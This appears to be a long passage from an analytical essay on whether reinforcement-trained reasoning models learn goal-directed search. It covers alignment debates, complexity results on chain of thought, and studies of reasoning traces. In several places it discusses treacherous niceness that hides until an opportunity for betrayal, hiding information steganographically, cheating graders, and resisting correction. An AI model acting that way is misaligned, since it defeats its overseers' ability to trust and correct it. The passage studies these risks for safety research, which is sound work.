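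A thin layer could still matter a great deal, because five bits are enough to pick one pattern out of 32. If one of the 32 is treacherous, the last stage of training could make it the usual one. The figure of 156 bits also depends on the length of the proof, because a random network is less likely to produce a longer text by chance. Counting bits this way shows where a model's competence came from but gives little evidence about which goals it serves. Byrnes warned that his rule might fail as developers scale up RLVR, and a commenter on his 2026 essay thought that the growing share of reinforcement learning should already have made him less confident.

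*The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the second step more strongly. It predicts that training on coding, hacking and games will make a model want to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain capabilities that would make it more successful in general. The last is an instrumental goal, and it is harder to derive from the training than the other two. If each attempt starts afresh and is rewarded separately, as in DeepSeek's recipe, training reinforces resource-gathering only when it helps within the same attempt. A model could generalize from this to a lasting drive to gather resources, but that is an extra assumption.

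### Longer attempts and the comparison with evolution

The pessimists often compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who search for ways to get other things they want. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues that natural selection built such an inner optimizer because of properties that deep learning lacks. For example, a mutation can help or harm an animal throughout its life, which favours abilities that work in many situations. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters to do better on individual examples. By one estimate, a human cortical neuron fires about 240 million times in 50 years, whereas an artificial neuron in a language model fires once per training example.

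A critic applied this argument to reasoning models. If long lifetimes select for general-purpose algorithms, long chains of thought should too, because they make a single training example much larger and use each neuron many more times before the reward arrives. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, so the network could run 65,536 times, instead of once, before a program scored the result. The human figure is still about 3,700 times higher.

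The critic's argument gives a reason to expect more general methods from longer attempts, but it includes no threshold at which a dangerous optimizer would appear. It also does not establish what the methods would be used for. A long maths exam can reward better ways of checking algebra. An equally long computer task, scored on the machine's final state, rewards predicting what actions will do, so it directly trains search over outcomes in a way the exam does not.

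### Demski on specifying values exactly

Demski's objection in *o1 is a bad idea* is about what the search aims at. He thought earlier language models were basically doing what they appeared to be doing, and that this was valuable. When someone asks ChatGPT for help with their taxes, it is basically trying to help with their taxes. When asked how to manufacture paperclips, GPT-4 does not recommend turning the solar system into them. Training on text had given the models ordinary human concepts that philosophers and computer scientists had failed to formalize.

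Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, show that these learned concepts have different boundaries from human ones. Demski thought the concepts were good enough for much useful work but "not robust to optimization". A system that searches hard for the highest score will tend to find cases where the learned concept of a good result is wrong. Training on outcomes reinforces any pattern that raises scores, so small scoring errors matter more, which is why Demski thought the old danger had returned.

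Demski's argument is strongest where developers extend the methods that worked for mathematics to tasks with a cruder score. When a maths problem has a known answer, the specification is close to exact, and a model that optimizes hard to meet that specification ends up with the right answer. No comparable check exists for good advice or a fair negotiation.

Commenters proposed several reasons why the danger might be smaller. One suggested process supervision, in which a second model judges whether each reasoning step is correct, relevant and understandable. This might keep the reasoning human-like, though DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps and abandoned the method. Another pointed out that when o1 backtracks, it relies heavily on what it learned from human text to choose its next step. More ambitious goals have less training data, so reinforcement learning might never move a model far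 from human patterns on the tasks where that would be most dangerous. Mathematics would be the exception, because a program can generate endless practice problems.

A third commenter ranked four designs from most to least safe: lightly trained models directed by an outside program, models with long chains of thought and safeguards to keep the reasoning faithful, the same models without those safeguards, and models that reason without words. The commenter expected the ranking by capability to be exactly the reverse, and so expected companies to move toward the less safe designs.

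### How Millidge's forecast has fared

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written two years before o1, Millidge expected the fixed length of a forward pass to hinder search inside a network, but thought search across several passes was possible if the model had some way of carrying information forward. A model might do this by steganography, hiding the information in innocent-looking output text. He thought this would be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, but noted that passing information forward is almost the whole purpose of a scratch-pad.

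A chain of thought is such a scratch-pad, and reasoning models do propose, check and backtrack there, so Millidge was right about the location. But he said only that a scratch-pad could be used for search, which doesn't help decide whether a given trace is a real search. The visible part of the process also uses ordinary words and doesn't need a hidden code.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* supported his view of single passes. It argued that a procedure that wastes computation and memory should lose out in training, because a network has a fixed budget of computation and training puts little pressure on it to be compact. The post was replying to earlier theorists, who had expected training to favour search because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact program. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a commenter expected a network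 between the two extremes, which would learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search far more efficiently.

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* made the stronger claim that gradient descent can hardly find looping optimization algorithms at all, but its writer withdrew the claim after reading research on transformers, the networks behind language models. The research indicated that a single attention layer, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, is close to one step of gradient descent, so a stack of layers can amount to an iterative optimizer. Millidge had mentioned an early hint of this, that language models can fit a line to new data points given in a prompt. Fitting a line is very different from comparing plans, and the writer who withdrew the claim still doubted that such results make a catastrophe likely.

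Millidge also predicted that if an amortized system's data make unsafe actions very unlikely, more computation would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the data. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the model's own successful attempts take the place of the data. If a grader accepts a solution that cheats, the model learns to cheat as one way of solving the task, and a closer fit to the successful attempts makes cheating more likely.

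### Search that anyone can redirect

After OpenAI released o1, two people argued online about whether its success refuted an earlier claim by one of them that search is ruinously inefficient. The person who had made the claim stood by it. He had expected for years that the first powerful AIs would be expensive to run, so better results from longer thinking did not surprise him. He thought a model that benefits from longer thinking was very different from a mesa-optimizer in the strong sense, which has an explicit goal and a retargetable search. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would be mesa-optimizers of this kind, and was uncertain about superintelligence.

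The critic answered that search is inefficient when it generates many candidates and prunes the bad ones, but need not be when heuristics and constraints guide it from the top down. The critic then argued that the o-series appeared to use the inefficient kind anyway, with the model proposing candidates and an evaluator pruning them. The evaluator might be the model's own judgement of how well a candidate meets the target in the prompt, or an outside tool such as a theorem prover. The critic added that if companies spend enormous sums on running these models, much capability will depend on inefficient search, and anyone will be able to redirect that search by changing the prompt or the evaluator.

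The sceptic agreed that near-future systems would be easy to redirect in this way, but said this was nothing new, since changing the prompt redirects any chatbot. If this remained true all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, and that models had never schemed or exploited systematic mistakes in their supervision. He found that outcome plausible, but argued that plans to find and replace an AI's internal goal are mainly of interest if alignment is a problem. The two also disagreed about whether anyone would spend billions of dollars on a single run, rather than across many runs.

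This exchange exposes a weakness in the third step of the pessimists' argument, because a method that can serve any goal can also serve the user's. But being easy to redirect by prompt is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When a model evaluates its own candidate answers, the prompt describes the target, while the model's parameters determine which answers it accepts. Suppose training has taught a model to accept any code that passes the tests. Users can easily switch it from one programming request to another, but in each it will aim to pass the tests rather than to produce working software. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned that the safety properties of a training objective may not carry over to the optimizer that training produces. An external theorem prover reduces this risk because its standard doesn't depend on the model.

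### The optimists on reward and habit

Before o1, Turner argued that reward determines how strongly training changes the parameters and need not be something the model pursues. Millidge drew a similar conclusion from his distinction, since an amortized agent only repeats and generalizes behaviour that led to reward. He connected this with shard theory, which treats an agent's values as learned tendencies that are each active in certain situations, and he hoped that developers could instil a general, fuzzy notion of human values in such an agent. The argument counts against the idea that a trained model must pursue reward, but it leaves open the possibility that a model has learned a habit of comparing plans by their results.

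Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued against the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden increase in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well, much as human abilities grew far beyond anything evolution had selected for. Pope noted that the animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps and lose the results when they die, while evolution only slightly adjusts the traits of the next generation. Pope argued that for the same thing to happen in AI for the same reasons, developers would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

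A reader later asked Pope whether reasoning models had brought the comparison back, since they have an outer process of training and an inner one of thinking. DeepSeek's published recipe is far from meeting his conditions. A single trace involves nothing like billions of learning steps, the inner process has no separately programmed objective, and the training scores every attempt. But it scores only the result, so the reasoning that leads there gets little supervision, which is closer to the human case. Systems that keep notes from one task to the next would move closer still, because the products of their thinking would no longer disappear.

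In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope advised against rewarding AIs for bad actions. The advice is sound, but it is hard to follow when the grader is a program that checks only the final answer or whether tests pass. A reader objected that Pope seemed to assume the people building AI would be aiming for alignment.

Another reason for optimism is that pretraining on a vast amount of human writing gives a model human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness before reinforcement learning has shaped its behaviour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses this point to question a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that current methods will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The essay concedes that a model could understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Yudkowsky and Soares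 make the same point about truth in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, where they deny that training an AI for truth-seeking would make it robustly care about truth.

The writer who withdrew the argument about looping algorithms kept another argument, that reinforcement learning teaches a model to steer particular kinds of situation in particular directions, and that when such a lesson generalizes badly, the result may be noise or harmless oddity. On this view, only a small share of the possible errors would lead a model to competently pursue something terrible. A commenter replied that companies are working to make agents that stay on a goal for long periods, and that if training did not achieve this, a simple program could keep restating the goal to the model. The commenter seems right about the direction of development. But a person supplies the goal in the commenter's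 example, so the reply supports the prediction that models will search over outcomes within a task more than it supports the prediction that they will acquire goals of their own.

Turner explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to be agentic, so their arrival does not refute him, but his reassurance now covers fewer of the models in use.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

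The most direct test is whether training a model to find answers also changes how it acts. Yudkowsky's claim about o1 implies that a model trained only on problems with checkable answers should also become more persistent and resourceful at getting past obstacles in the world, including those people put there on purpose. If such models improve greatly at mathematics but act no differently as agents, then a model can get better at searching for answers without getting better at searching for ways to bring about outcomes. Training some copies of the same base model on maths and others on agent tasks would show which kind of training changes their conduct.

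The fourth step could also refer to either a longer chain of thought or more reinforcement learning. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping a trained model's parameters fixed and varying how long it thinks. If thinking itself brings out the pursuit of outcomes, the model should pursue them more when its chain of thought is longer. If training creates the tendency, the model should show it even in short answers.

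A model's errors can also help show whether it has a persistent unintended goal. If it does, its mistakes should favor the same outcome across different tasks and repeated runs. It should sometimes accept a worse result now for an advantage later, and it should resist new instructions that conflict with what training rewarded. A model that relies on imperfect habits should make more varied mistakes.

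Good behaviour in ordinary use is weaker evidence than it appears, because the treacherous niceness that Byrnes describes looks the same as lasting niceness until the model has an opportunity for betrayal. The 2026 interview came about because the interviewer had found Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code surprisingly capable, yet still friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes can attribute that to the large part of the model that came from imitation. But he will have to give up the exchange rate if developers make reinforcement learning a much larger part of training and tests that offer models a convincing opportunity for betrayal find no more treachery than before.

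## When search inside a chain of thought beats repeated guessing

The pessimists start from the claim that hard problems require exploring options. Theorists have made part of this claim precise by working out how much a chain of thought adds to what a model can compute, and when using earlier failures to guide later attempts takes far fewer tries than guessing independently.

### What a chain of thought adds to a single pass

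A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so theorists compare it with a circuit of logic gates whose depth (the longest path from input to output) is also fixed. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² rather than 2ⁿ. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with n. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit and join these circuits together, and the result has fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially.

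A chain of thought lets a transformer compute more steps in sequence than its fixed depth allows. If a computation has 1,000 gates in a row, each taking the previous gate's output as input, the model can compute one gate, write the result as a token and read it in the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a chain of T steps can simulate a circuit of T gates, because each written token resets the depth to zero. The chain has to be long, because a transformer stays in TC⁰ if its chain grows only logarithmically with input length. With polynomially many steps, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (PTIME). These include problems solved by a tree search that visits only polynomially many positions.

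The gap between one pass and a long chain depends partly on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME. If the two were equal, a wide enough transformer could in principle do in one pass whatever a polynomially long chain can do. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Two months later, AI systems settled several other famous conjectures about computation. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by solving the logic problem 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That is still far more than polynomial time, and the result doesn't show how to fit every polynomial-time computation into a fixed depth. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the same month is about the difficulty of approximating solutions to optimization problems. Neither result affects the TC⁰ conjecture, which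 remains unproved.

One version of the result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. If a transformer's precision stays constant as inputs grow, a single pass can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class that provably excludes even majority vote. A chain of thought then lets the transformer solve problems that a single pass can't.

All these results concern how difficulty grows with the size of the input. But the Game of 24 always has four numbers and at most 7,680 expressions, so the theory doesn't rule out a large enough network checking them all in one pass. The results also concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its parameters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that such results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively.

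*Let Me Think!* (2025) applies the theory to the choice between one long chain and many short ones, using the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. If that problem is too hard for a single pass, as most theorists believe, one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones.

### A model of attempts and corrections

A model that already knows the right procedure only has to carry it out. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, studied the case in which it has to try, fail and try again. They treat the base model as a prior, meaning that it gives each possible next step some probability before any attempt has failed. A step here is a unit of reasoning, such as a line of algebra, and not a token. After a failed attempt, the model reflects and flags one step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts that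 begin the same way. If ℓ₀(a) is the base model's logit for step a (the raw score that it converts into a probability), then after n(a) flags the logit is

ℓ(a) = ℓ₀(a) − η n(a)

Each flag multiplies the odds of the step by e^(−η). With η = 0.5, the value used in the researchers' simulations, a step that has one alternative and starts at a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.38 after one flag and to 0.007 after ten. Everything that would follow the step also becomes less likely. Failed attempts stay in the text, as they do in a real trace, and the model may resume from any earlier point that doesn't come after a flagged step. The process ends when an attempt is correct.

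If a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, and the model has a 0.5 chance of choosing the right one, an independent guess gets all 20 right with probability 0.5²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Ruling out the wrong first step would discard half of the possible traces, while ruling out a wrong last step would discard only one.

Every failed attempt has a first error, where it leaves the correct path. That path has n = 20 points with W = 2 options each, and one option at each point is correct, so there are n(W − 1) = 20 possible first errors. If reflection always found the first error, and a single flag ruled it out for good, the model could fail at most 20 times before it succeeded.

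Real reflection would be less reliable, and Wolf and colleagues allow for this in their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model finds a correct solution within

T = Õ( nW m_r + (nW / (p_r η)) log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²) log(1/δ) )

attempts. Here m_r is the number of times the model must fail through the same error before its reflection on that error becomes reliable, and p_r is the chance that reflection then identifies the first error. γ is the lowest probability that the base model gives to a correct next step, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. Since γ appears only inside a logarithm, a correct step that the base model thinks unlikely adds little to the bound. For fixed values of the other constants, T grows roughly in proportion to nW, while the number of independent guesses grows exponentially with n.

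The figure of 40 leaves out all of these constants, and they matter in practice. If m_r = 2, p_r = 0.5, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, and the model should succeed with 90% probability, the explicit bound in the proof is about 5,300 attempts, while independent guessing would need about 2.4 million. With 40 steps instead of 20, the bound rises to about 11,400 attempts and guessing to about 2.5 trillion. The figures of 5,300 and 11,400 are upper bounds, so a model with these constants might need far fewer attempts, but its advantage over guessing can be enormous even if it needs thousands.

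The theorem is also stated in terms of attempts, not tokens. If a step takes 50 tokens and the model writes out every attempt in full, 40 attempts take 40,000 tokens, which is within the 65,536-token limit DeepSeek set for R1-Zero, but 5,300 attempts would take 5.3 million. A real model therefore needs either to reflect very well or to usually resume partway through an attempt instead of starting over.

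### Late detection and misplaced praise

The advantage disappears if reflection catches only errors near the end of an attempt. Wolf and colleagues consider a model that flags no steps in the first half of an attempt until it has eliminated every wrong step in the second half. A wrong first step leads to at least 2^(n/2) different late errors, and each failed attempt removes at most one of them. In the 20-step example, the model could fail about 1,000 times and still have the same 0.5 chance of getting each early step right. If each attempt starts from the beginning, the model will get through the first ten steps only about once in 1,024 attempts, however good it becomes at the last ten.

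Between these extremes, the computation needed depends on how late the error is flagged. For example, a student may see that an answer is absurd without knowing which line went wrong. If reflection can come up to Δ steps after the first error, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of 1 + W + W² + … + W^Δ, where W is the number of options per step. With two options per step, a delay of three steps multiplies it by 15, and a delay of ten steps by 2,047.

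Rewarding steps that look right can lower the chance of solving the whole problem. If the model mistakenly approves a wrong step and raises that step's logit by 0.5, the chance of choosing the correct alternative in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Wolf and colleagues conclude that eliminating wrong steps is much more robust than reinforcing right ones, because a model generally can't confirm that a step is correct without solving the problem. A failed attempt, however, must contain an error.

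Part of this contrast comes from the setup of the comparison. The main theorem assumes that reflection never flags a correct step, whereas the result about praise concerns a case where the model praises a wrong one. Flagging correct steps also does harm. An extension of the theorem allows reflection to flag each correct step up to d times, and the number of attempts then grows roughly in proportion to d. Search therefore remains efficient with a moderate number of false alarms, but loses much of its benefit if the model flags correct steps very often.

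### How a model could learn the procedure

Nobody programs the rule for lowering logits into a reasoning model, so it would have to come from training. Wolf and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate the transcripts of an efficient searcher inherits most of its success rate, and that the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with n and W. They also consider a simplified version of RLVR in which training adds one attempt at a time, each conditioned on the earlier attempts and flags. If reflection is right with probability p_r, the best way to add an attempt is to lower the logit of a flagged step by

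η = log( p_r / (1 − p_r) )

so that reflection which is right 90% of the time divides the odds of a flagged step by nine. The researchers describe this as an idealization and not a model of how RLVR actually proceeds.

The result weakens the contrast between search and habit. A network that has learned to avoid flagged steps is still amortized in Millidge's sense, but running it repeatedly produces a search that can solve problems its first guess would almost always get wrong.

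### Checks on real models

Wolf and colleagues first tested whether a model can find early errors. They inserted one mistake into chains of arithmetic and solutions to equations, and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the earliest wrong step. It often named the right step and sometimes a later one. The task is easier than reflection in a real trace, because the model was told there was an error and the steps were short and clearly separated.

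They then took traces for problems from the 2025 AIME, written by two of the small models, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1. They cut each trace roughly every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer immediately 100 times from each cut to estimate its chance of being right. In traces that ended in a correct answer, the chance usually climbed toward 1 in several stages, with some reversals. In traces that failed, it stayed low and fluctuated. Most passages between one "Wait" and the next changed the chance little, but some lowered it and a few raised it a great deal.

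The rise in successful traces is weak evidence of search. The researchers selected traces that ended correctly, so the chance of a correct answer had to be high by the end, and a straightforward derivation with no rejected options would also show a gradual climb. The jumps at self-corrections are more informative. In a separate test, the researchers made the model answer, added the word "Wait", let it continue and asked again. On some problems its success rate went from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, and on others it stayed the same or fell. Reflection can therefore change the answer substantially, but the model could do new reasoning after each "Wait", so the test doesn't show that it improved by locating an error and avoiding it.

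The theorem assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has flagged, but real models do. When models always chose the most probable token, 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed AIME traces returned repeatedly to a beginning the model had already rejected, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 44% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Sampling tokens at random lowered the shares to 48%, 38% and 28%. Larger models looped less, which suggests that the assumption may fit frontier models better, though the researchers tested none.

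### Explorers that skip branches

A search can also fail by missing options. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe an explorer looking for any of m solutions at the ends of a tree with two branches at every fork. At each fork it overlooks one of the branches, and everything beyond it, with a fixed probability. If q is the probability that it doesn't, and d is the depth of the tree, its chance of finding a solution is

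p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The term q^(d−1) is the chance that the explorer skips nothing on the way to a particular solution. It fails only if it misses all m of them. For q = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.99998 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.15 |

A systematic explorer would succeed every time. On problems with depth 5 and ten solutions, the careless explorer would fail only about twice in 100,000, too rarely for a test to distinguish the two. At depth 40, with the same habits, it would fail on most problems. A high score on shallow puzzles with many solutions is therefore poor evidence of systematic search, and a sudden collapse on harder ones need not mean that the model has begun to reason differently. Lu and colleagues argue that the reasoning models of 2025 wander like the careless explorer. A better test would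 vary the depth while keeping the number of solutions small.

The formula makes some strong simplifications. It treats the paths to different solutions as independent, although neighbouring paths share branches. It gives the explorer more than d × 2^d moves, which is about 44 trillion at depth 40, so no real system could search such a tree exhaustively. It also assumes the explorer skips branches at random. The practised player of the Game of 24 skips nearly all of the tree too, but she skips the parts unlikely to contain a solution. Skipping branches is a weakness only if a model skips good ones about as often as bad ones.

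### Backtracking and parallel sampling in small models

Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner comparison because researchers choose every training example. A common test is Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. A program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it must also use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, but combining 6 with 5 gives 11 or 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 solves the puzzle. A model can be trained on the written record of such a search, including its dead ends.

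Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 texts of this kind, produced by 12 simple search programs. Only 57% of the texts reached a solution. They trained a second model on 500,000 correct solutions with no dead ends. On new puzzles with four numbers, the first model solved 51.3% and the second 25.7%, although the first had seen far fewer correct solutions. The first model's moves did not closely follow any one of the 12 programs. After more training that rewarded correct answers, versions of this model solved about 36% of a set of puzzles that the programs had failed to solve when generating the training texts. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve.

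Comparing one long attempt with one short one favours the long one, which uses more computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking with repeated independent attempts, giving both the same amount of computation. One model learned from the written searches of a depth-first program, which follows each line to its end before backing up. The other learned only from correct solutions, but could make many attempts and got credit if any was right. The independent attempts did better on Countdown, and backtracking did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

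Imitation explains part of the result on Countdown. The backtracking model made many of the same mistakes as the program it had learned from, which solved only 57% of the puzzles, and enlarging the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The model trained on solutions found most of its answers within ten attempts. Writing out every move also wasted computation. When the researchers removed one step from the written searches, so that the backtracking model had to work it out internally, the model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102.

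The researchers attribute the difference between the games mainly to depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, whereas a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells. To test this, they joined two Countdown puzzles into one, and independent sampling's lead shrank or reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, backtracking lost some of its lead in the larger of two models, but the smaller one showed no clear trend. This fits the theory, in which guessing suffers most on long problems. The evidence is suggestive, since it comes from two games with 200 test puzzles each.

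Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. The backtracking model went on to solve nearly 70% of the puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and its searches resembled that program's less than before. The other model learned to solve most of the puzzles that had previously taken it up to 64 attempts on its first attempt. Its answers also became much less varied, so extra attempts now helped little. The effect of the same training thus depended on what each model had learned beforehand.

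The theorems and the puzzles all concern search over answers. A step is wrong if no correct solution continues from it, and trying it uses only tokens. The equations of Wolf and colleagues could also describe an agent, with actions as the steps and a desired result as the correct answer, but only if the agent could undo each failed attempt. It can't undo sending an email, for example. To search this way, it would have to try out its actions in a safe environment or predict their effects. None of this work tests whether a model that learns to search for answers also learns to make such predictions.

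## What the written reasoning shows

Small models trained on puzzles write their moves in a fixed notation, so a program can check every option they try, but large reasoning models write prose, with asides and changes of mind. To test whether that prose records a search, researchers must first turn it into a tree in which each branch is an option the model considered. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, treat a trace as a search tree written out as a single sequence, where the model extends a partial solution, drops it when it fails and goes back to try another. They suggest that the model may have an advantage over conventional search programs because it can use everything it has written so far, including its failed attempts. *ReJump* uses a similar tree and records the order in which a model visits its steps, so that a jump to a distant step marks backtracking or checking.

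The trees differ from model to model. According to *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 cut off detailed exploration earlier than a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and returned sooner to its first steps. But the trees show only what a model wrote, and the branches may not have affected its answer. To test whether they did, researchers need a task in which both the options and the final choice are easy to identify, such as a board game.

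### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021), who used the game to study how people plan, counted about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The game is also less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

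The tournament had 27 models, with three counted twice because they played at two levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the companies release only summaries of the reasoning. GPT-5 converted the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14 into trees. For example, if a model considers playing at cell A, imagines the opponent replying at B or C, and then mentions cell D without looking further, the tree has two branches, A and D, and only A has anything below it. On 140 traces that had also been converted by hand, GPT-5 produced the same tree 75% of the time, and its errors typically involved a single move.

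Models with larger trees won more games. With the same parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. More reasoning therefore improved its play, but the larger trees may not explain the improvement, because a longer trace also contains more of everything else.

A tree's breadth is the number of first moves considered, and its depth is the number of moves ahead that its longest line reaches. The researchers fitted win rate to both measures at once. Win rate rose with breadth (β = 0.075, p = 0.0025) but not with depth (β = −0.015, p = 0.82), where β is the slope and p is the chance of a slope at least that steep if there were no real relationship. The fit included only 14 models, and those with broad trees tended to have deep ones too, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

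The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, so a typical trace went about as far as the opponent's first reply. Chen and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 4 to 6 moves for people, rising with expertise. Earlier researchers inferred the human figure by fitting a planning model to players' choices, so it includes moves that people considered silently. The figure for language models leaves out anything they computed without writing it down.

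### Which branches predict the move

To find out which parts of a tree a model acted on, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting its move. All four use a score h(s) for a board position s, which rewards central pieces and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the same for the opponent. They differ in how they get from h to the value V of a candidate move:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best reply available.
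- The myopic rule takes V = h(s) for the position straight after the candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discounted rule mixes the two: V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ V(s′), where s′ is the position after the best reply. With γ = 1 it becomes the full-tree rule, and with γ = 0 the myopic rule.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

Suppose a model considers two moves. The first scores 5 immediately, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the score to −10. The second scores 3 immediately, and the worst reply to it lowers the score to 2. The full-tree rule predicts that the model will choose the second move, and the myopic rule predicts the first.

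The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that had enough usable trees. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worst, so the list of candidates in a trace helps predict the move. In earlier work on people playing the same game, by contrast, a tree-searching rule predicted moves better than a myopic one.

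The finding depends partly on how board positions are scored. With a more general set of board features, γ was still zero for 10 of the 13 models, but it was 0.21 and 0.23 for two others and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. Deeper lines of play apparently had some influence on those three. "Myopic" also understates the foresight in a rule that counts the opponent's unblocked lines of three, because a player who blocks such a line is already allowing for the opponent's next move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats tended to win more. The models seem to have had this much foresight but made little use of the longer lines of play they wrote out.

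### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can predict a model's move even if the trace didn't influence that move. Chen and colleagues therefore edited finished traces from three models and had each model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final choice, so that the model couldn't copy it. Removing only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table gives the share of moves that changed when they removed more of the trace.

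| Also removed | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Everything about the largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| The chosen move's branch, except paragraphs that mention only that first move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs only about the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

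The first row shows that the written reasoning affects the choice of move, but also that the model picked the same move in 40% to 68% of turns after all the analysis of that move was removed. The edited traces still began with a description of the board and its threats, which may have been enough to determine the move.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. A paragraph that calls a move strong counts as shallow because it mentions only that move, even if the model reached that verdict by working through the replies. Removing the replies can therefore leave the result of the lookahead in the trace. The models could also write no more than 64 new tokens before choosing, too few to redo the missing analysis. To test whether the verdict depends on lookahead, an experimenter could change an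 imagined reply deep in the trace, let the model reason on from there and see whether its verdict changes.

The researchers suggest several reasons why a model might write out lookahead without using it. Its attention layers may be poor at carrying values back from positions scattered across a long text. It may have learned to react to striking threats instead of comparing the ends of lines. Or ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often gets them wrong. Training also does little to discourage unused lookahead, since a method like DeepSeek's credits every token of a correct attempt equally.

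All of this evidence comes from one game. Many of the strongest models are made by companies that hide their reasoning traces, and those models might plan differently.

### Repeated and skipped options

Lu and colleagues, who used a formula to show how a search that skips branches can still pass easy tests, also catalogued errors in real traces. They gave six models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, eight tasks such as factorizing numbers, counting islands on a grid and the Game of 24. The models had to write each step in a set format so that a program could compare it with correct working.

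Some errors damaged the search itself. Models stopped before covering all the options, backtracked to the wrong point, or examined positions beyond the end of a list. In other cases, models wasted effort by repeating options they had already tried. Given 2, 8, 12 and 13, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it gave a correct answer. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, alternated between two candidates 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Models also made bookkeeping errors, in which they used out-of-date information, miscalculated, or gave a conclusion that didn't match their working.

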